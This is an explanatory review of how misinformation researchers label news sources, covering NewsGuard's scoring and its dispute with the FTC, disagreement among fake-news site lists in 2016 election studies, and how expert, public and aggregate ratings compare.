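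NewsGuard's scoring rules could produce this result without any favouritism towards China. A site that fails on false content loses the same 22 points whether it publishes such content every day or just often enough to fail. A state newspaper that fails on false content can still earn points for labelling advertisements, naming its editors and disclosing that the government owns it. The rules do take state ownership into account in one respect, since a government-owned outlet can fail on false content for uncritically quoting its owner's false claims.

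The comparison between China Daily and Newsmax is also less informative than it seems. NewsGuard gave Newsmax a score of 20 in December 2024. If that score still applied, China Daily could have more than twice as many points and remain well below 60, and a study that splits sites into two classes at 60 would label both unreliable. Twice the score doesn't mean twice the reliability, because the score only adds up points for the criteria a site passes. Still, the critics reasonably argue that a total combining truthfulness with disclosure can be a poor guide to which outlet to believe.

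NewsGuard had already answered the general charge of bias in its February court filing. It argued that its criteria are nonpartisan and gave examples of conservative outlets that score higher than liberal ones, with Fox News above MSNBC, the Washington Examiner above the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller above Daily Kos. It added that two advocacy groups had published reports within a few months of each other, one accusing it of bias against conservatives and the other of bias in their favour.

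Selected pairs of sites are weak evidence, because NewsGuard and its critics can each find pairs that suit them among thousands of sites. Criticism from both directions does not show that a rater is neutral either, because one set of critics may be right. Multipolar has a different complaint, that NewsGuard is too kind to established media. It objects that the analyst who gave the German public news site Tagesschau 95 points also worked as a freelancer for public television.

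In the audit, which compared many more sites, right-leaning sources averaged 26.4 and left-leaning ones 60.6. Only a third of the sources have a political label, and most of those are American, but the labels matched manual coding and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings 83 percent of the time. The gap could come from biased raters or from real differences between the sites. Lühring and colleagues think an inherent bias against conservative sources is unlikely. They favour real differences because, in their view, the United States has a great many right-wing sites that do not follow professional editorial practices.

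They give three reasons. Their search for missing sites found no political pattern, which is good evidence that NewsGuard does not select sites by ideology. Its ratings also correlate with those of other raters, but raters can share a bias. Lühring cites research finding that false information circulates more in right-wing circles. Some research of this kind, including the study of politicians' links that the auditors repeated, relies on source labels, so it can't independently confirm that the labels are fair.

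A direct test of bias would have people judge the same articles and corrections without knowing which site they came from. The audit did not include such a test, and the authors acknowledge in their slides that the database is not reproducible and that they "can't validate it". Bias is unlikely to explain the whole 34-point gap, but the evidence can't rule out a smaller bias in judgements that require discretion, such as whether a news report contains too much opinionated language. One such judgement is enough to change the class of a site that scores near 60.

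### The Federal Trade Commission case

The dispute has reached the courts because companies use NewsGuard's ratings to decide where to advertise. In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote that NewsGuard and another rater, the Global Disinformation Index, had "led collusive ad-boycotts". In January 2025 Ferguson became chairman of the FTC, which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. On May 20, 2025, the agency sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena. It made 31 requests covering the period since January 2018, including requests for documents on how NewsGuard reached its ratings and for the identities of its customers.

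Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* sets out the FTC's case. It is investigating whether advertisers and their agencies illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers, using lists of sites supposedly unsafe for brands. A company may decide on its own to avoid a publisher, but an agreement between competitors to do so can violate competition law. The FTC says it did not single out NewsGuard, since 17 demands in the investigation were still outstanding.

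The FTC also restricted the use of such ratings through a condition on a merger. In June 2025 it approved the advertising company Omnicom's purchase of its rival IPG, provided that the merged company made no agreements to direct advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax and other commenters argued that this did not go far enough. In September the FTC expanded the definition of such viewpoints to include views on "the veracity of news reporting" and on "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". NewsGuard calls the result a blacklist. The FTC replies that the condition does not name NewsGuard and applies to any similar service. Both statements can be true, because the expanded definition closely matches what NewsGuard's scores measure.

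NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026, in the federal district court in Washington. It argues that the agency is punishing it for its opinions, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the demand for documents is an unreasonable search under the Fourth. NewsGuard had earlier told the agency that its legal costs exceeded 28 percent of the revenue from its services for advertisers. The FTC answers that every investigation imposes costs and that NewsGuard has not changed what it publishes. It adds that in January its staff treated all but five of the 31 requests as satisfied, after NewsGuard had produced 41,183 pages.

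According to Techdirt's *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex* (2026), by mid-April the FTC and eight states had persuaded the three other big advertising agencies to agree not to use NewsGuard. The district court denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the FTC's actions during the lawsuit. MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reported in June that NewsGuard had asked the appeals court to reverse that decision.

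The D.C. Circuit appeals court heard the case on October 6. According to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026), NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, told the judges that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties. The judges questioned what kind of harm the investigation and the merger condition had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The harm matters because a retaliation claim requires an action serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again. The court appears not to have ruled on the appeal by early December 2026.

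MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters* reports that in an earlier case in the same court, a panel voted 2 to 1 in October 2025 to keep an injunction against the FTC's investigation of Media Matters, a watchdog group. In the order, Ferguson tries to distinguish the cases by noting that Media Matters had identified a specific article as the reason for the retaliation, whereas NewsGuard had not.

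These cases concern the limits of government power, so their outcomes would not show whether NewsGuard's ratings are accurate or biased. In an earlier case, Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued NewsGuard for defamation in 2023. A federal court in New York dismissed the suit in March 2025, holding that the ratings were protected editorial opinion. That holding does not establish that the ratings are a good measure of reliability.

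### Depending on one licensed database

NewsGuard's data is proprietary, and researchers must pay for a licence to use it. To check a published result, they also need the dated copy of the ratings that the original study used. With newer ratings, they could follow the same method and get a different percentage, as the auditors did with the politicians' links.

A licence can also determine which labels a study uses. The 2018 edition of a large collection of news articles included NewsGuard's ratings, but the next edition, *NELA-GT-2019* (2020), dropped them because NewsGuard had changed its terms of service. It instead offered a combined label of reliable, mixed or unreliable, calculated entirely from Media Bias/Fact Check's assessments. A researcher who switched from NewsGuard's ratings in the 2018 edition to this label in the 2019 edition would have changed the ground truth as well as the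 articles.

The conflict with the FTC adds a financial risk, because advertising clients help pay for the ratings that researchers use. If NewsGuard loses enough of this income, it may have to rate fewer new sites or review existing ones less often, which would make its scores less current. Its criteria and cut-off could stay the same, so researchers would need to check the date of each site's last review to notice the change.

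Researchers can reduce their dependence on NewsGuard by repeating their analysis with another set of ratings. The study of politicians' links did this with its separate list, whose compilers rated each domain once for accuracy and once for transparency. Having two ratings would distinguish the Valley Courier, which publishes false health claims, from the Hilltop Bulletin, which publishes none but does not name its owner.

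## Five lists of fake news sites applied to one election

In *Higher Ground?* (2020), Bozarth, Saraf and Budak tested how much a finding can depend on the choice of list. They analysed the same tweets about the 2016 American presidential election 15 times, pairing each of five lists of fake news sites with each of three lists of mainstream sites. The tweets came from daily random samples of 5,000 that mentioned Trump and 5,000 that mentioned Clinton. About a million of those posted between December 2015 and the end of 2016 linked to a listed site. Fake news sites accounted for anywhere from less than 3 percent to more than 40 percent of the news shared, depending on the lists used.

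### Where the lists came from

In 2016, Zimdars started a list, later known as OpenSources, as a class project. *False, Misleading, Clickbait-y, and/or Satirical "News" Sources* lists six things to examine: a site's domain name, "about" page, sources, writing style, design and social media posts. Zimdars or a volunteer librarian then gave the site up to three tags. Some tags are mild, such as "unreliable", which covers sites that "may be reliable" but need further checking. The file also includes sites tagged "reliable" or "political" and sites that nobody had reviewed. Bozarth and colleagues removed these, which left 786 sites. A researcher who treated the whole file as fake news would include the Christian Post, which is tagged "reliable" and "political".

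PolitiFact (2017) listed every site on which its staff had found at least one deliberately false story since they began checking stories for Facebook in December 2016. They started a month after the election, but some of the stories were older. One listed site was the lifestyle site UrbanImageMagazine.com, which had repeated a hoax about rat meat sold as chicken wings and later told PolitiFact it "had no idea" the story was fake. PolitiFact classified such sites as having "some fake news", and had separate classes for parody sites, imposters and fake news sites proper.

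In *Here are all the ‘fake news’ sites to watch out for*, Couts and Wyrich of the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, reproduced the list of sites that Zimdars's team had tagged "fake". The copying shows in Bozarth and colleagues' data, where sites with Zimdars's other tags were roughly 70 percentage points less likely than sites tagged "fake" to be on the Daily Dot's list.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Yu (2018), in *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media*, merged five earlier lists into one of 673 sites. The largest was an early version of Grinberg and colleagues' list, with its black, red and orange classes. The others came from PolitiFact, BuzzFeed, FactCheck.org and a study by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler. According to Bozarth and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues dropped PolitiFact's four classes and labelled every site on its list fake. Two of the 50 most popular sites on the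 merged list, Indiatimes and the satirical Babylon Bee, came only from PolitiFact's list.

The longest list comes from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose staff review sites submitted by the public. More than 500 submissions were waiting for review when Bozarth and colleagues wrote their paper.

| Fake news list | Sites | Class for sites of mixed accuracy | Defunct sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 1,183 | "mixed" | 30.9% |
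| Zimdars | 786 | "unreliable" and "clickbait" | 40.6% |
| Allcott and colleagues | 673 | red and orange | 64% |
| PolitiFact | 327 | "some fake" | 68.9% |
| Daily Dot | 175 | none | 62% |

The mainstream lists are longer. Media Bias/Fact Check supplied 1,685 sites, and Alexa's news category supplied 5,497. Vargo, Guo and Amazeen had identified another 2,649 by reading the sites' content.

More than 20 studies had used one or more of these eight lists, but most of the makers disclosed little about how they judged sites or checked their judgements. Bozarth and colleagues found no such information for the PolitiFact, Daily Dot and Alexa lists. They report a measure of agreement between raters only for the list by Vargo and colleagues. PolitiFact did publish its rule for including a site, but the rule doesn't show how much of the site's content was false.

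### How far the lists overlap

Close to half of the fake news sites appeared on only one list, and 5.7 percent appeared on all five. Bozarth and colleagues compared the lists two at a time using Jaccard similarity, the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It runs from 0, when the lists share nothing, to 1, when they are identical. For example, if one list contains sites A, B, C and D, and another contains C, D, E, F and G, they share two of seven sites, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/7, or about 0.29.

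The lowest score was 0.08, between Media Bias/Fact Check and the Daily Dot, and the highest was 0.48, between PolitiFact and Allcott and colleagues. More than half of the pairs scored 0.1 or less.

Low scores partly reflect the lists' different lengths. Even if Media Bias/Fact Check had listed all 175 of the Daily Dot's sites, the score would have been 175/1,183, or 0.15. A score of 0.08 means the two lists shared about 100 sites, more than half of the Daily Dot's list.

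The highest score results from copying. Allcott and colleagues included all 325 sites they took from PolitiFact, which gives a score of 325/673, or 0.48. Yet lists with no known connection can score almost as high, so the score alone can't show whether an overlap comes from copying or from agreement. *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019) compared a 581-site version of OpenSources with a 500-site list from the company Metacert, and described the two as independently developed. The lists shared 331 sites, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 331/750, or 0.44.

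List makers disagreed even about popular sites, so the lists' different lengths do not fully explain why they differ. Of the 50 most popular sites on Allcott and colleagues' merged list, 33 came from only one of the five original lists. List makers agreed more about sites that invent stories. Bozarth and colleagues found that sites Zimdars had tagged "fake" were more likely to be on other lists than sites with milder tags such as "bias" or "junk science".

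### Why prevalence ran from 3 to 40 percent

Bozarth and colleagues calculated prevalence as

prevalence = F / (F + M)

where F is the number of tweets linking to sites on the fake news list and M is the number linking to sites on the mainstream list. They then repeated the calculation without sites of mixed accuracy. If X is the number of tweets linking to those sites, the formula becomes (F − X) / (F + M). The mixed sites stay in the denominator, so they still count as news but no longer as fake news.

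In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tweets, 700 link to newspapers, 250 to a popular partisan site of mixed accuracy, and 50 to sites that make stories up. A narrow list of fake news sites contains only the sites that make stories up, while a broad list also contains the partisan site.

| | Narrow list | Broad list | Broad list without mixed sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets counted as fake news | 50 | 300 | 50 |
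| All tweets counted | 750 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prevalence | 6.7% | 30% | 5% |

In the real data, dropping the mixed sites reduced the range to between 1.3 and 20.1 percent. These sites have a large effect because people share them often. The average mixed site received between 700 and 2,400 tweets, depending on the list, compared with 150 to 660 for the average mainstream site.

Mixed sites therefore account for roughly half of the percentage-point gap between the highest and lowest figures. Without them, the highest figure is still about 15 times the lowest, so agreeing on how to treat mixed sites would not reconcile the lists. Much of the remaining gap is probably there because longer lists catch more links.

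Counting every article from a mixed site overstates how often people shared invented stories, while leaving the site out misses its false stories. A study that reports both figures at least shows how much the choice changes the result.

A reader of a study that uses only one list can't see this uncertainty. Budak analysed the same collection of tweets in *What happened?* (2019), using the list by Allcott and colleagues and Alexa's news category. Users who shared mainstream news outnumbered those who shared fake news by about four to one. Budak sensibly chose the Allcott list for its coverage and its makers' thorough checks. But when Bozarth and colleagues later counted users instead of tweets, the share who had posted at least one link to a fake news site ranged from 3.9 to 55.7 percent, depending on the list.

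### Findings that held across the lists

In all 15 pairings, fake news made up a growing share of the news that people tweeted between mid-June and mid-November 2016. The median increase was 0.09 percentage points a day in tweets about Clinton and 0.03 in tweets about Trump, or about 14 and 5 points over the five months. Budak had also found a steeper rise in tweets about Clinton. The results agree more in direction than in size, since a rise of 14 points is impossible with a list that yields a prevalence of 3 percent.

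Lists with few sites in common can produce the same trend because most shares go to a small number of popular sites. Jaccard similarity misses this because it gives every site equal weight. If two lists have only one site in common but that site receives 90 percent of the shares, their daily figures will rise and fall together. The daily figures from Zimdars's list and Media Bias/Fact Check's list had a correlation above 0.9. The Daily Dot's list diverged most from the others.

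However, the 15 pairings amount to at most about five independent tests, because changing the mainstream list hardly altered the results. The number is lower still because the Daily Dot's sites came from Zimdars and PolitiFact's were all on the list by Allcott and colleagues.

The lists may also share a bias towards showing a rise. Their makers were looking for fake news sites during and after the campaign, and Bozarth and colleagues suggest that this is why the lists agreed most for the general election. The makers could more easily have missed sites that were active during the primaries but had faded by the autumn, in which case every list would undercount fake news early in 2016 and exaggerate the later increase. Results for other periods were less consistent. During the primaries, 60 percent of the pairings showed no trend in tweets about Clinton, and after the election 67 percent showed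 a decline in tweets about Trump.

The topics that each group of sites stressed were also stable across the lists. Bozarth and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups articles by the words they contain, and kept 15 topics that matched human judgements well enough. These covered 49 percent of the articles. The two groups differed clearly on nine topics, and each difference ran in the same direction for every pairing. On average, 22.5 percent of mainstream articles covered the election contest itself, compared with less than 15 percent of articles on fake news sites. About 10 percent of articles on fake news sites were about Clinton's emails, twice the mainstream share. Fake news sites also gave more space to sexual scandals and Clinton's health, and less to the economy and climate.

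Bozarth and colleagues treated the results from the 15 pairings as separate observations when testing which differences were significant. Because the lists overlap, this overstates the evidence. The consistent direction of the differences is more persuasive than the significance tests.

The choice of mainstream list probably mattered so little because a few big outlets dominate mainstream sharing. In Budak's analysis, several mainstream sites, including the New York Times and Fox News, received more than 30,000 shares each, and no fake news site did. Any reasonable list will include those outlets, and adding thousands of small local papers contributes few links.

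### Why the results on scandals changed

Bozarth and colleagues also tested whether the share of fake news changed in the three, five or seven days after campaign events. After scheduled events, such as debates and party nominations, the share generally fell whichever lists they used. Mainstream outlets may have published more, which would lower the share even if people shared just as much fake news.

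After scandals, the share of fake news rose when measured with Zimdars's list and fell when measured with PolitiFact's, with each list paired with Alexa's news category. A researcher using only one of these lists could have concluded either that scandals increase fake news or that they displace it, depending on the list.

The timing of the events also makes the estimates fragile. The Access Hollywood tape of Trump and a leak of Clinton campaign emails came out on October 7, two days before the second debate. News about the FBI's inquiry into Clinton's emails came out on October 28 and again on November 6, two days before the election. Even the three-day windows overlap, so the statistical model had very few days of data with which to separate the effects of the scandals from those of the scheduled events. A small change in which sites are counted could therefore reverse the result.

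### How lists age

By the time of the study, between 31 and 69 percent of the sites on each list were defunct. These figures are probably too low, because Bozarth and colleagues counted a site as defunct only if its home page timed out or returned an error, and an abandoned domain that is for sale may still display a placeholder page. Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) checked for both dead sites and domains for sale in *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*. Of 55 sites on a list from BuzzFeed, 70 percent still returned a page, but only 35 percent were live and not for sale. Of the sites in Media Bias/Fact Check's regularly updated ratings, which include reliable sites, 96 percent were live and not for sale.

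*The Rise and Fall of Fake News sites* (2021) found that the median fake news site was active for about two years. Some publishers move their site to a new address instead of closing it. The owners of YourNewsWire, which four of Allcott and colleagues' five sources had listed, moved it to newspunch.com in 2019 and blamed Facebook's fact-checking for their lost revenue.

Defunct sites on a list cause little error in a study of 2016 tweets, because the old links still match the list. But when a researcher applies an old list to new posts, fake news can seem to decline even if people share as much of it as before, because they post fewer links to the listed sites and the list misses links to their successors.

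Bozarth and colleagues compared December 2016, June 2017 and December 2017 versions of three lists. The lists' makers tended to add popular sites first, along with satire and sites that invented stories. They added less popular sites and milder categories, such as clickbait, later. As with NewsGuard's database, a newer version therefore catches more links, but a larger share of them may lead to sites that are only mildly unreliable.

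The list makers rarely removed sites or changed their categories, so a site that improved would usually keep its old label. The exception was the Daily Dot, which cut its list from 98 sites in late 2016 to 25 in mid-2017 and later expanded it to 175, without explaining each change.

New datasets can also contain old labels. Zimdars stopped updating OpenSources in 2017, but 632 of the 2,672 domains in the 2026 dataset by Loth and colleagues come only from that list, so the labels for those domains are about nine years old.

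### How labels pass from list to list

Zimdars combined an original list with "numerous other lists on the internet" and readers' suggestions. The team reviewed every site it tagged, partly by searching for earlier reports on the site by fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. Grinberg et al. and Guess et al. both drew on the fact-checkers' lists and on Zimdars, and Allcott et al. merged the resulting lists. A site can therefore appear on four lists because of one fact-check.

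Later researchers have sometimes counted such repetition as confirmation. *Sub-Standards and Mal-Practices* (2023) checked its labels against several lists, naming OpenSources and Melissa Zimdars as if they were separate sources. Loth and colleagues describe the 193 domains that OpenSources shares with the Iffy Index as "independent corroboration". This description is partly fair because the Iffy Index relies on Media Bias/Fact Check's own reviews, but the overlap would be stronger evidence if Zimdars's team had not consulted other lists and fact-checkers.

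In iMediaEthics' *Poynter's list of 515 'unreliable' sites was itself unreliable*, Zimdars said that left-leaning sites often asked to be taken off her list, while right-leaning ones attacked it publicly. As a result, more left-leaning than right-leaning sites came off, which made the list less politically balanced. Anyone who later copied the list also copied that imbalance, and a researcher using it to compare liberals and conservatives would somewhat undercount fake news among liberals.

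The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, tried to produce a cleaner list by combining five others. Its index, *Unreliable News Sites*, dropped the 51 percent of their 1,043 sites that were inactive and kept the other 515. It was meant to use only lists with original data, but one of the five was OpenSources. Poynter published the index on April 30, 2019, and withdrew it two days later after complaints. Barbara Allen, Poynter's managing editor, wrote that a review had found inconsistencies between the index and the databases behind it. PolitiFact's editor told iMediaEthics that PolitiFact's list had been accurate when published but that staff had not reviewed it in some time.

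Researchers still use these lists. The set of unreliable sites that Li and Gao used in 2026 combines lists from BuzzFeed, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Wikipedia with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) took 350 of its sites from a list that others had made by merging sources such as OpenSources, PolitiFact and Snopes.

### Choosing lists for a study

The level of fake news a study finds depends heavily on the list it uses, so a percentage means little without the list's name, date and treatment of mixed sites. Trends and comparisons are safer, but the scandals show that researchers have to test each one. Bozarth and colleagues recommend using lists that give different results. The lists by Media Bias/Fact Check, Zimdars, and Allcott and colleagues gave similar results, while PolitiFact's and the Daily Dot's differed from these. Running an analysis with both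 Media Bias/Fact Check's list and PolitiFact's would therefore be more informative than using two from the first group. The two results indicate a plausible range, though the true figure could lie outside it if both lists miss the same sites.

This matters for trends too. Allcott and colleagues' main finding was that Facebook users' interactions with listed sites fell by more than half after the 2016 election, while shares of the same sites on Twitter continued to rise. The number of Facebook interactions per Twitter share dropped from about 45 to 15. The drop remained when they left out any one of their five source lists, and when they kept only the 116 sites that appeared on at least two. But PolitiFact and FactCheck.org had compiled their lists while checking stories for Facebook, so Facebook probably knew about many of the listed sites and could act against them. Allcott and colleagues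 acknowledge that their results may not capture misinformation that Facebook was unaware of, and swapping one of these lists for another would not reveal that misinformation.

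## Whether experts, the public and language models rate sites alike

Lists of fake news sites have few entries in common, but experts who score sites tend to rank them similarly. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found a positive correlation between every pair. It also merged the sets into a single score (PC1) for 11,520 domains. Ratings by ordinary people and by language models offer a partial check on the experts' judgement.

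### Six sets of expert ratings

Four of the sets came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, the Iffy Index, and the list that Lasser and colleagues compiled for their study of politicians' links. Another came from Ad Fontes Media, an American company. At least three of its analysts, with left, right and centre views, rate each article. The last came from eight professional fact-checkers, who rated how much they trusted each of 60 sites.

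| Set | Domains | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Credibility and transparency |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and political bias |
| Iffy Index | 1,388 | Whether a site belongs on a list of unreliable sites |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and political bias |
| Eight fact-checkers | 60 | Trust |

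Lin and colleagues converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated the correlation between each pair of raters' scores for the sites both had rated. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The highest is strong, but at 0.32 one rater's scores account for only about a tenth of the variation in the other's.

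The scores for five sites show where raters differ.

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four gave the New York Times a high score. They disagreed most about Common Dreams, a left-wing site. The fact-checkers trusted it less than Breitbart, while Media Bias/Fact Check rated it well above Breitbart.

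### How PC1 fills the gaps and merges the scores

Most raters had not scored most of the sites, so Lin and colleagues first estimated the missing ratings (imputation). They then used principal component analysis to combine each site's ratings into a single score. An invented table with four sites and three raters shows both steps.

| Site | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
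| Lake Herald | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
| Civic Review | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Union Signal | 0.3 | 0.6 | missing, estimated at 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Miracle Digest | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 |

Rater 3 never scored Union Signal. Rater 3 scored each of the other three sites 0.1 lower than rater 2 did, so a sensible estimate for Union Signal is 0.5. Lin and colleagues used a program that makes such estimates with decision trees, using all the available ratings and refining them over several rounds.

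Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three columns that spreads the sites out most, called the first principal component (PC1). Rater 1 gets about one and a half times the weight of each of the others here because rater 1's scores vary more. The last column shows the sums rescaled to run from 0 to 1. PC1 captures 90 percent of the variation in the table, compared with 68 percent in the real data.

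The estimate for Union Signal counts rater 2's opinion a second time, so it gives that opinion no independent support. This matters for PC1 because so much of the data is estimated. Excluding the Iffy Index, the other five sources supplied only 29 percent of the possible ratings. The fact-checkers rated 60 of the 11,520 domains, so 99.5 percent of their column is estimated.

Lin and colleagues also made several versions of the estimates and kept the one with the highest average correlation between raters. The correlations between the completed columns are therefore poor evidence that raters agree. The range from 0.32 to 0.86 doesn't have this problem, because it comes from real ratings only.

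NewsGuard does not allow others to publish aggregates that include its ratings, so the public version of PC1 leaves them out. The sizes of the sets imply that NewsGuard was the only rater for at least 1,800 of the domains. The public scores for those domains are based on estimates of the ratings other raters would have given, plus a default value from the Iffy Index. Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from that index a 1, the best possible score, even though many had never been considered for it. The site What Does It Mean got a 1 for this reason, although Media Bias/Fact Check had scored it 0.11.

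In support of the score, simulations by Lin and colleagues showed that their method recovered missing ratings fairly well. Weighting sites by their importance on the web hardly changed the correlations, and including NewsGuard's ratings gave very similar results. PC1 is probably good at separating Reuters (1.00) from Infowars (0.05), but small differences mean much less. For example, PC1 puts MSNBC (0.59) slightly above Fox News (0.53), whereas NewsGuard told a court in 2026 that it scored Fox News higher.

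### Why raters can agree when lists barely overlap

Lin and colleagues' correlations are consistent with the low overlap that Bozarth and colleagues found between fake news lists, because a correlation between two raters uses only the sites that both scored. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check both rated 1,691 sites, 17 percent of the 9,703 that at least one of them rated, so their correlation leaves out the other 8,012.

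Overlap between lists of unreliable sites also depends on the cut-off score each rater uses. Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media gave Fox News almost the same score, 0.58 and 0.61. With a cut-off of 0.60, Fox News would be on Media Bias/Fact Check's list of unreliable sites but not on Ad Fontes Media's. At the same cut-off, 80 percent of the sites rated by the fact-checkers would count as unreliable, but only 29 percent of those rated by Ad Fontes Media.

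If one rater scored every site 0.2 lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly, but the lower scorer would report far more unreliable news. Lin and colleagues warn that prevalence is likely to vary considerably with the ratings and the threshold. Their results support using expert scores to compare the average quality of the news that different groups share, but don't establish whether 3 or 40 percent of the news shared in 2016 was fake.

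### Media Bias/Fact Check as the free default

Media Bias/Fact Check assesses a site's wording and headlines, fact-checking and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. Reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. They also look for claims by the site that failed fact-checks by members of the International Fact-Checking Network in the past five years. They grade factual reporting separately from political bias, so a site can lean strongly to one side and still get a high grade for accuracy.

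Five stories are a small sample. If a tenth of a site's stories are false and reviewers pick five at random, they have a 59 percent chance of seeing no false story. Existing fact-checks reduce this problem for well-known sites but do little for obscure ones that fact-checkers have never examined.

The method also leaves a lot to the reviewer's judgment. The site describes it as a mix of objective measures and subjective analysis. In 2018 a writer in the Columbia Journalism Review called it "an armchair media analysis", and a Poynter Institute article called its method "in no way scientific". But Broniatowski and colleagues reported in 2022 that the site's scores correlated at 0.81 with NewsGuard's, which would be surprising if its reviewers judged carelessly.

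Researchers use it mainly because it is free, covers thousands of reliable and unreliable sites, and grades them at several levels. It also rates outlets outside the United States. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, chose it because they needed one expert source for both American and German outlets, though they note that its left–right scale was designed mainly for American politics. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* used it alongside NewsGuard so that the findings would not depend on one organisation's definition of an unreliable site.

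The Iffy Index, the combined label in NELA-GT-2019 and PC1 all draw on Media Bias/Fact Check, so studies that use labels with different names may rely on the same reviewers.

### Whether the experts are independent

Agreement between raters is weaker evidence of accuracy when they share mistakes. Suppose two raters each sort sites into two classes and get 90 percent right. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82 percent of sites: 81 percent that both get right and 1 percent that both get wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they will agree on every site but still get 10 percent wrong.

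The six sets are partly connected. The Iffy Index and Media Bias/Fact Check are in effect one set of judgements. Media Bias/Fact Check uses the work of members of the International Fact-Checking Network, and the eight fact-checkers came from that network. Lasser and colleagues' list also draws on fact-checkers. A single fact-check could therefore have lowered a site's score in several sets.

NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check each review sites themselves, so their correlation of 0.81 is more informative. With agreement this high, neither set of ratings is likely to mainly reflect one reviewer's quirks. But both organisations value good sourcing and mark down loaded language, so both could underrate an honest small site that uses activist language. Lin and colleagues argue that agreement among raters with different criteria suggests the differences between sites "may be veridical". They accept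 that any bias common to all the raters would remain in the first principal component of the ratings (PC1).

### Ratings by the public

If experts rate right-leaning sites low because of their own politics, a panel that includes many conservatives should rate those sites differently. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) surveyed 1,010 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and 970 through Lucid. Participants said how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 that produce fake news. The fact-checkers in Lin and colleagues' comparison had rated the same 60 sites.

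According to an account of the study quoted by Price (2019), Democrats and Republicans had similarly little regard for hyperpartisan sites and for lesser-known sites that spread false information. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) reports that individual ratings in the study varied with the rater's ideology, but the combined ratings of both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. Rand told MIT News that this approach looked promising for removing "really bad content".

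The crowd did much worse when Pennycook and Rand excluded ratings from people who did not know the source. People probably distrust names they have never heard of, and they are often right to do so because most fake news sites are obscure. The same habit would lower their ratings of a new local newspaper. Some of the agreement between the public and experts may therefore reflect how well known a site is.

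Partisan differences are much larger among well-known outlets. Wenzel Neves and colleagues compared Media Bias/Fact Check's grades for factual reporting with a YouGov survey of trust in 27 American outlets. The correlation was 0.72 for Democrats and 0.77 for independents. For Republicans it was negative (−0.47), though not statistically significant. Across 20 German outlets, the correlation was 0.86 among people who agree with the mainstream media and close to zero among those who reject it.

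These results are compatible with Pennycook and Rand's. Two people can agree that a hoax site is worse than public radio and still disagree about which television network to trust. Raters agree more easily when a test includes more fake news sites.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) used the public's ratings of news sites to examine claims that social media companies punish conservatives unfairly. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 presidential election. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that Twitter was 4.4 times more likely to suspend Trump's supporters than Biden's. Trump's supporters also shared significantly more links to sites rated untrustworthy, whether the raters were a politically balanced panel or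 only Republicans. Similar patterns appeared in datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

According to MIT Sloan (2024), unequal suspensions are therefore not in themselves evidence of biased policies, since a neutral policy could produce them. For source labels, the Republican-only panel matters most. If only liberal raters saw a difference between the two groups, it should have disappeared when Republicans did the rating. It didn't, which is good evidence that the direction of the difference is real. This doesn't show that experts have the size of the difference right, and because the panels judged whole sites, they could have misjudged particular links.

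Community Notes, a program in which users of X add corrections to posts, provides evidence that doesn't rely on source labels. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (2025) found that users flagged 2.3 times more posts by Republicans than by Democrats as misleading. A post counted as misleading only if a diverse group of users agreed, and professional fact-checkers were not involved. This supports the same conclusion about the direction of the partisan difference, though users choose which posts to examine and may not examine both parties' posts equally closely.

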